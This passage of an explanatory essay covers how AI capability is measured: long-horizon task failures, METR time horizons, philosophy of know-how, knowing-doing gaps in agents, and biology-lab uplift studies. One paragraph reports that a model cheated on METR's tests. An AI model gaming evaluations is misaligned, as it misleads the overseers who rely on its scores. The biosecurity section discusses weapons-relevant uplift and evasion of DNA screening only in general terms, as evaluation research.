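Other remedies worked less well. Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not protect Gemma3 models. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks used up the space available for text, so accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely benefited, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this suits only tasks where older information no longer matters.

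Similar failures may occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of failures in one, 33% in another and 48% in the third resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because it's often a matter of opinion whether a step in a realistic task was wrong.

### Two thousand steps in one turn

The researchers also measured how many words a model could handle in a single turn while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried failed beyond about six words. With written reasoning, the limit was 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If GPT-5's error rate had been constant and its errors independent, it would have made about one error per 10,000 steps.

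These figures are from 2025 and are not directly comparable with Qwen3-32B's 15 turns, which were measured at a 50% success rate with one word per turn. They do show that a model's measured ability to execute a task can change greatly without any new facts about the task. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even a few steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of the same model, completed over 100.

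Adding up numbers is unusually simple because the steps never vary and there is only one right plan. The researchers therefore describe improvement on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A model could also, in principle, learn to add many of the numbers at once instead of one after another. To rule out that shortcut, the researchers repeated the single-turn test with chains of multiplied 2×2 matrices, which are harder to process in parallel, and got similar results.

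The models also had no tools. An agent that could write and run a short program would add up thousands of numbers without error, so an evaluator can't assume that an agent whose scaffold lets it run code would fail in the same way.

### Measuring tasks in human time

Real work doesn't divide neatly into countable steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. The time horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

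METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It pairs each model with a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small practice set, and runs the agent six times on every task in the main set, with limits on time and the amount of text. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

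Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early 2026 horizons were about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

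METR published its latest measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using a new test set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the task length has grown almost fiftyfold in about 20 months.

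METR's measure covers all four components of a capability at once, so a longer horizon doesn't show which of them improved. METR also counts length differently from Sinha and colleagues. It treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. Adding 2,000 numbers would count as short for the same reason. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem, so it depends heavily on noticing and fixing mistakes.

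METR's results also provide a check on the formula's assumptions. If an agent made errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln(0.5) / ln(0.8)). GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong), so the actual ratio was about 5.5. The comparison is rough because both horizons come from the same simple curve and are not independent estimates, as METR (2026) explains in its notes on the measure's limitations.

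METR found that tasks of similar length varied widely in difficulty for the agent, which would produce a ratio like this. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, the GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help with the mixed group but not with the tasks the agent always failed. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

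### What time horizons leave out

The exact lengths are uncertain, especially for the strongest models. METR (2026) enlarged its test set in January but wrote that it still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update address this problem, but the human time for long tasks is more likely to be estimated than measured.

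Errors in human task-completion times affect METR's time horizons more than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

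A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

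Results also depend on what counts as finishing a task. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of its tests. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. For dangerous tasks, counting every shortcut as a failure could be a mistake, since a malicious user may care only about the result.

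Most of METR's tasks have had clear instructions and results that a computer can check. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. The November update added more tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

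Performance in real workplaces shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on agents' performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of that gap is disputable because Naam estimated the longer horizons from the models' scores on a different index rather than METR's own measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, which would lower any agent's success rate.

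METR's main measurements cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has found that time horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ greatly in length, and it expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model that can finish a week of programming may therefore have a horizon of minutes or months on another kind of task, and only testing it on that kind of task can show which.

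## Knowing the parts and doing the whole

The models that Sinha and colleagues tested could look up a number and add two numbers, but they soon made mistakes when they had to do both repeatedly. Perhaps they lacked one more piece of knowledge, such as a rule for combining the two operations. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether an ability is ever just a matter of knowing enough facts.

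### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argued that it is not. He was attacking a view he called intellectualism, which holds that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some truth or rule and then acts on it. His argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that doing anything intelligently requires first considering a rule, and considering it intelligently.
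2. Considering a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly, for example by picking a rule that doesn't fit the situation.
3. So considering the rule intelligently would require first considering another rule, about how to consider rules.
4. The same applies to that rule and to every one after it, so nobody could ever begin to act.

People do act intelligently, so the supposition must be false.

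Ryle also imagines a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player could memorise and recite them all and still play badly, because he might not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or might not see how to apply it. Explaining how to apply it would only give him another maxim to apply. Ryle concludes that knowing how to do something does not consist of knowing facts, and that it comes first, because discovering a fact takes skill.

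### Stanley and Williamson's reply

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in 2001. Ryle's regress argument works only if people must deliberately consider knowledge before using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an everyday counterexample. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door without thinking about it, yet acts on the knowledge that this is how the door opens.

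According to Stanley and Williamson, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some particular way, that it is a way to swim. This definition seems too easy to meet, because an instructor could point at a swimmer and truthfully tell a pupil, "That is a way you could swim", and the pupil could believe her and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson reply that the pupil knows the right fact in the wrong form. To know how to swim, he must grasp the fact in a practical way (under a "practical mode of presentation"), not only by watching.

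Critics object that this answer assumes the ability it should explain, and Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more precise by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can carry out, so a system that represents a task this way can perform every part of it.

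The regress argument is weak against this newer intellectualism, which doesn't require anyone to consider a rule before acting. The chess player example is a better argument, and intellectualists who appeal to a practical form of knowledge largely concede it, because they accept that someone can recite a fact about how to do something without being able to do it. The two sides' slogans also overstate their disagreement. Stanley and Williamson (2017) write in *Skill* that knowledge depends on skill, as when a baseball outfielder knows where a ball will land through his skill at fielding.

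### What each view implies for the locksmithing models

Suppose the manual model recites the whole procedure for opening a lock. Ryle would say this shows only that it can recite the procedure, and that more facts won't help unless it can already apply them. Stanley and Williamson could say that the model knows a way to open the lock, but only in the sense that the pupil at the poolside knows a way to swim.

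In Pavese's version, whether an instruction is practical depends on the system that receives it. The robot arm can carry out "Lift the second pin", but the manual model can't. If someone connects the manual model to an arm that accepts such commands, the same instruction can be carried out without any change to the model's weights.

The robot arm that learned by practice is the opposite case, since it opens the lock but can't state any facts about it. Ryle would say that it needs no hidden facts, just as a good cook may never have considered any general truths about cooking. An intellectualist would say that it has tacit knowledge of a way to open the lock, meaning knowledge it can't put into words. The intellectualist view, unlike Ryle's, gives us reason to expect that a search of the arm's model could find some representation of the method, though it may not match anything in the manual.

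Both views give an evaluator the same advice, which is to test the model by giving it a lock. But "knows how" is a poor label for what that test measures. Stanley and Williamson allow that someone can know how to do something they can't do, as when a ski instructor teaches a stunt she can't perform. Other philosophers hold that knowing how to do something always requires being able to do it. The term "executable capability" avoids this dispute.

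### Facts and skills in the same weights

One might object that none of this applies to a neural network, because it stores both facts and skills in its weights. Training on a locksmithing manual and practising on locks would adjust the same weights, and nobody could separate them into those that hold facts and those that hold skills. Recalling a fact is itself a learned skill, and Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography model seemed to lack facts when it actually lacked the skill of recalling them.

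The objection is right about the weights, but the distinction is between things a system can do, so it doesn't need a physical boundary. Ryle never claimed that skill was a separate component, and he pointed out that a tidy room doesn't contain an extra piece of furniture that makes it tidy. A model can pass a test of recitation and fail a test of performance, even if both depend on the same weights.

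The objection does create a problem for judging a model by its facts alone. If the model has no separate store of facts, an evaluator can't find that store free of hazards and conclude that the model's skills are harmless too.

People treat explanations as evidence of ability because testing it directly takes too long. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, suggest that this is what the concept of understanding is for. We can't watch a pilot handle every possible emergency, so we look for signs that she understands flying, and if she does, we expect her to cope with unfamiliar conditions. They also argue that a system trained only to predict accurately, with no pressure to explain itself, will tend towards understanding that is powerful but opaque. If so, judging a model by its explanations could lead us to overestimate or underestimate what it can do.

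### Combining two facts

The simplest test of whether a model can put parts together uses only two facts. Ryle also describes a man who has memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle calls this "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession".

Researchers test models with two-hop questions, in which the model needs the answer to one question to look up the next. For example, "In which city is the maker of this lock based?" requires the name of the maker and then the maker's city. *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often models failed a two-hop question after answering both of its parts correctly. Models in the GPT-3 family did so about 40% of the time. Larger models knew more of the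 individual facts, but this failure rate stayed roughly the same.

A model tested on real facts may have seen the combined answer in its training data. To avoid this, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on fictional facts. The models could answer two-hop questions about these facts if they wrote out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance when the two facts came from separate training documents, but they could combine facts that had appeared together in training or in the prompt. A later version of the paper reported that models could also combine facts without written reasoning when one was fictional and the other came from their original training.

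Written reasoning helps because it splits a two-hop question into two single-hop questions, and the first answer is already in the text when the model answers the second.

### Potemkin understanding

Knowing a concept's definition is another example of knowing a part without necessarily being able to do the whole task, which here is applying the concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. People who can do one can usually do the other, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poem wrong. A few well-chosen questions, which the paper calls a keystone set, are therefore enough to show that a person understands a concept.

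Models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. If so, passing the keystone questions is much weaker evidence that they understand. Mancoridis and colleagues call it "Potemkin understanding" when a model answers these questions correctly but still has the concept wrong. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme.

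The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined a concept, then judged whether examples fitted it, generated an example that met certain constraints, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The failure rates below cover only the concepts that a model had defined correctly.

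| Task | Reported rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the actual share of errors because the researchers rescaled it so that guessing would score 1. Classification therefore had the fewest errors, although its reported rate is the highest. Models also differed considerably, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

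The researchers gave examples of errors that they thought no one who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the same tests, so these figures have no human baseline. Some of the correct answers were also matters of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, so a model's "error" could be a reasonable disagreement.

A second experiment didn't depend on human labels. The researchers asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether the text was an example of that concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, but it still failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

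### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong action

The Potemkin experiments tested a definition and its use in separate tasks, so a model could have given the right definition in one and failed to retrieve it in the other. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) required the model to work out the right action and then take it within a single response.

They used a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between several options with different average rewards. Here the options were coloured buttons. The agent has to balance pressing the button that has given the best rewards so far against trying others that might be better. A well-known algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus for buttons the agent has rarely tried. The agent then presses the button with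 the highest score.

Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 steps each. The researchers counted its reasoning as correct if the button it scored highest was the one UCB would have chosen, and 87% of its reasoning met this test. But even when its reasoning was correct, the model chose the button it had scored highest only 21% of the time. More often, it chose the best button it had already tried (58% of the time, or 64% according to the paper's introduction). The researchers call this failure to act on correct reasoning the knowing-doing gap.

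Gemma2 27B is small and old by current standards, and reinforcement learning narrowed the gap in even smaller versions of the model. We therefore can't tell from this result whether stronger models have the same problem.

### Does the gap persist in newer models?

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested four newer models in July 2026. Each model managed a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks, deciding every week how much stock to order and how to ship it. Six hidden problems could occur, such as a congested port, a failing supplier or a closed canal, and the model had to infer them from weekly reports. Every order required a written explanation, so the researchers could compare the model's account of the situation with its actions.

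Losing money in such a game could mean that an agent misread the situation or that it responded badly. Earlier tests often couldn't separate the two, because they compared agents with a reference strategy that had access to hidden information. Deb and Krishnan's reference strategy receives only the reports that the agent receives. Each week it calculates the probability of every hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the action that works out cheapest on average. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that keeps topping up stock to a fixed level and ignores all warning signs. An agent's skill score shows where its costs fall between the two:

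skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference strategy)

In one game, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference strategy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple rule, Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the reference strategy saved $2,169, so the model's skill score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. An agent with a score below zero would have saved money by following the simple rule.

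| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average skill score | Games cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but their results were very different. The two with negative scores noticed problems slightly sooner than the other two. In one game, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure, then ordered 80 units on top of the 117 already on their way, although customers were buying only about 20 a week.

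The reference strategy has the advantage of using the exact probabilities that govern the game, such as how likely a congested port is to stay congested, while the agents got only a description in words. Some of the shortfall could still come from ignorance, since an agent can notice that a port is blocked without knowing how long it will stay blocked. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the negative scores, because the simple rule didn't use those probabilities either.

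Deb and Krishnan also counted how often an agent ran out of stock in a week when it had correctly identified a problem. During long disruptions, this happened 34% to 43% of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence of failure to act. Across all the games, agents ran out more often in weeks when they noticed a problem than in weeks when they missed one, probably because severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to withstand.

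### Looking for the gap inside a model

A written explanation might leave out things the model represents, so Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used probes in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, move through a 9×9 grid, where it had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. It could see the whole grid at every step. The probes used the model's activations to estimate where it thought it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. A separate method used the model's moves to infer how much it valued each situation.

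The researchers combined these estimates into a measure of how far the model's move fell short of the best one available:

R = max over a of E[V(a)] − E[V(chosen move)]

V(a) is the inferred value of the situation that move a leads to, and E is the average over all the situations the model might believe it is in, weighted by the probes' probabilities. R is zero if the model makes the best move given its own beliefs and values. A model that is wrong about its situation can still score zero, so R distinguishes poor choices from lack of knowledge.

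The gap, R, averaged 0.467 across 3,194 decisions when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. It was no smaller in the 2,465 decisions where every probe gave the right answer, averaging 0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 after. On situations missing from its training data, the position probe identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards, so reasoning didn't narrow the gap by giving the model a clearer picture of the grid.

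These numbers depend on the inferred values, which are not very reliable. The values correctly predicted the model's moves in new situations only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Errors in these values could explain much of the measured gap, especially before reasoning.

Other results from the same study don't rely on those estimates. In three cases, the model correctly reported a wall in a certain direction and still chose to move into it. As the model reasoned, the researchers also tracked which move it favoured and asked it factual questions about the grid. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of its answers changed in only 14 of those cases. Most changes in its preferred move therefore didn't come from correcting a mistake about the grid.

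Deb and Krishnan mention two more studies from 2026 with similar findings. In strategic games, models' internal beliefs about their opponents were often accurate but only weakly connected to the models' own actions. In decisions about whether to use a tool, a probe could read from the activations both the model's need for the tool and whether it would use it, but the two signals diverged in later layers.

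### Why models fail to use what they know

Ryle's weak chess player could fail because the right maxim didn't come to mind or because he couldn't apply it. Models might fail for the same reasons, and a flawed test could also make a competent model appear to fail.

The experiments with fictional facts are good evidence that models can struggle to combine facts, since the models had learned both of them. But the experiments don't fully rule out a problem of recall. The answer to the first question is the cue for the second, so a model that never writes it down may not retrieve the second fact at all. A clearer failure to combine facts occurred in *STOCKTAKE*. Claude Sonnet 5 had run out of stock but ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way. In the same note, it mentioned the long delays at the port, where those units were stuck, but it didn't conclude that the stock wouldn't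 arrive in time.

Some of GPT-5.4's mistakes may come from failing to recall information when it was needed. The game let agents lock in the current shipping price, and the instructions described this option. Yet in 87% of the games where shipping prices spiked, GPT-5.4 never used it, even though its notes mentioned the spikes. GPT-5.4 may have failed to recall the option, or it may have considered and rejected it. Failed recall is plausible because Calderon and colleagues found that leading models fail to recall many facts they have encoded.

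In the bandit experiment, Gemma2 27B seems to have been strongly biased toward buttons that had already produced rewards. Neither of the earlier explanations fits this case well, because the model had already identified which button to press. When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the UCB algorithm, so it could evidently choose well between buttons it had tried but was bad at trying new ones.

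Flawed tests probably explain part of the gap, particularly where the right answer was a matter of opinion or the researchers had to infer a model's values. They less convincingly explain GPT-4o contradicting itself or the losses in *STOCKTAKE*, where the simulator calculated the costs.

The cause of these failures matters when testing for dangerous capabilities, because some of them are easy to fix. Letting a model write out its reasoning can help it combine facts, and a checklist in the scaffold can keep it from overlooking options. A small change to the game was enough to force Gemma2 27B to try every button. These changes add no knowledge of the subject, so a model that can recite a dangerous procedure but fails to carry it out may need only a small change to succeed.

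## Biological knowledge and laboratory work

Knowledge of laboratory biology may not be enough to do the work, even with a checklist or room to reason in writing. A person or machine has to handle living cells and tiny volumes of liquid. This also takes tacit knowledge, which written instructions leave out and people usually learn through practice or by working beside an expert.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

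In the natural sciences, the idea comes mainly from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises his argument, from 1966, that scientific progress relies on traditions, learned practices and unspoken standards as well as on explicit methods. The sociologist Harry Collins later sorted tacit knowledge by the reason it is hard to pass on. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, use a similar division:

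- *Unwritten*: someone could write it down, but nobody has, or the text is hard to find. A locksmith may know that one brand of lock has a stiff third pin and never have mentioned it.
- *Bodily*: it consists of muscle memory and trained senses, such as the feel of a pin as it sets.
- *Social*: it belongs to a group whose members each know a part, such as a workshop where one person cuts the picks and another uses them.

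A language model may well contain laboratory tricks that usually go unwritten, because somebody may have described them in a thesis or a forum post. It is much less useful for learning how something feels to the touch, and it can't transfer a team's way of working together.

### Does a lack of know-how stop weapons work?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has long argued that making biological weapons takes hands-on expertise that written instructions can't replace. Her main example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet anthrax weapon that one institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant had samples and extensive written procedures, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Production took five years, partly because the staff also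 had to adapt the procedure to local equipment, conditions and expertise.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues from such cases that teams and organisations hold knowledge no single member has, and that this knowledge tends to disappear when the group breaks up. Secret programmes usually begin with little expertise, and secrecy makes it harder for them to learn. Producing a biological agent is only the first of several stages, each requiring different skills. She argues that AI advice doesn't remove these obstacles, because people without a background in the subject can't tell when the advice is wrong.

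Brent and McKelvey (2025), writing for the American research organisation RAND, reply in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight. They argue that most of what people call tacit can be broken down into separate abilities that a model could explain in words. As evidence, they cite Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but taught himself difficult chemistry from online sources and built a bomb. They also cite conversations in which three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a procedure for producing a virus.

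Neither piece of evidence shows how a novice with a model would do in a biology laboratory. Breivik's case shows that a persistent person can sometimes succeed without training, but people who tried and failed leave fewer records. The conversations show what information a model can provide, but not what a person could then do with it, which is the point in dispute.

The Soviet case also has limits, because it concerned a state trying to produce a weapon in a factory, decades before people could buy standard laboratory kits and watch demonstrations online. Revill and Jefferson take the middle position that information technology has eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge.

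Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio identify the skills a dangerous project would need and estimate how long they take to learn. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a procedure in the right order and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which are widespread. American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. But those students had teachers, and the learning times are the researchers' own judgements. Experiments can test how far untrained people get without teachers and how much a model helps them.

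### Whose ability is it?

The ability to do laboratory work could belong to a model alone, a person using a model, or an agent with laboratory equipment. A model alone can answer questions, design DNA or write code. A person using a model can ask it for advice and carry out that advice by hand. An agent with laboratory equipment can give instructions to robots.

A model's high score on a quiz doesn't guarantee that a beginner using it can carry out the task, because the beginner might ask the wrong question or lack the manual skill. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with ordinary resources such as the internet.

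### Tests of the model alone

WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues created, requires the least doing, because the model only has to pick one of four answers.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory practice, with questions about troubleshooting problems that a student would usually take to an experienced colleague. The model has to pick out every correct statement from a list, so a blind guess has a one in 16 chance of being completely right with four statements, and one in 1,024 with ten. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them in early 2025. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below the experts to comfortably above them within a year.

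These results indicate that models have a good deal of unwritten practical know-how. But experts wrote the questions in technical language. A novice in the lab would first have to notice that something was wrong and then describe it well enough for the model to help.

Agentic tests require the model to produce something that works. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tools and three tasks, and a program graded the results. For comparison, experts with a PhD or equivalent experience had up to five hours to do each task without AI.

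| Task | Experts' mean score | Best models' score |
|---|---|---|
| Design short pieces of DNA that join into a longer one | 0.33 | 1.00 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Write a program for a robot that handles liquids | 0.20 | 1.00 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Get DNA designs past suppliers' safety checks | 0.22 | Below the other two tasks |

Every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. The models were weakest on the third, for which no published method exists, so they seem to be better at applying documented techniques than at inventing new ones. Some scores are less certain because three recent models refused the third task every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused the first in more than half of its attempts.

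The experts' low scores don't show that they would do badly in a laboratory. Each task needed programming as well as biology, and some of their mistakes were coding errors. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven models on specialised biology software and found them better at recalling what programs do than at using them. Many scored about 80% when asked which program performs a given function. All did worse when they had to choose a program for a realistic scenario, and most couldn't operate the software with perfect consistency. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working unsupervised.

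Lee and colleagues also added biological information to the instructions, to imitate a user who knew more. It didn't reliably help, and on one task many models appeared to do worse with it. The likely reason is that the extra facts were unrelated to the agents' mistakes, such as mishandling a data file.

Agents also have trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave agents everything known at the time, and asked for the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right new one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed, so they seem to have failed to recall or apply it at the right moment, as in *STOCKTAKE*. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the 95% interval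 for GPT-6 Astra runs from 34% to 48%.

### Two trials with novices

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public laboratory trial of AI uplift, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

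The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They had to work out which materials to use and could repeat each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

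Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three tasks. But the AI group did better on some intermediate measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

At about the same time, Scale AI and SecureBio tested novices on computer-based biology, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people without science backgrounds answered sets of questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience typically did one coding task each, with or without AI.

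| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Laboratory tasks by hand | Questions and coding on a computer |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Measure of success | Completing all three core tasks | Accuracy |
| Internet only | 6.6% | About 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

The second study's main finding is that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a large effect.

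On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, and those with AI outscored the experts. The models' safeguards did little to limit this help, since 89.6% of the AI users showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

### Why the results differ

The obvious explanation is that the laboratory tasks required physical skill. Participants had to produce living cells or a usable sample, whereas the computer tasks only required an answer. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to keep a sample sterile better than text does.

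Physical skill doesn't explain all the results. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge a cell's health from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor. In an earlier laboratory pilot by Anthropic, with only eight people and fairly basic procedures, everyone did surprisingly well and AI made no visible difference. Assembling DNA proved much harder than growing cells, and part of that task was choosing the right materials, which someone could do entirely at a computer.

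Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined that task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the AI group's conversations and notebooks. Sixty of the 77 participants had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people finished, so most seemed to have failed during the lab work. But many had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, only 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of them also used the right method. The models had often given incorrect advice.

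Among people who had a workable plan, 12 of 29 succeeded (41%), compared with 21% under the original count. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. Even with a workable plan, 17 people failed. Missing knowledge and missing skill both held novices back, and the original scoring hid much of the missing knowledge.

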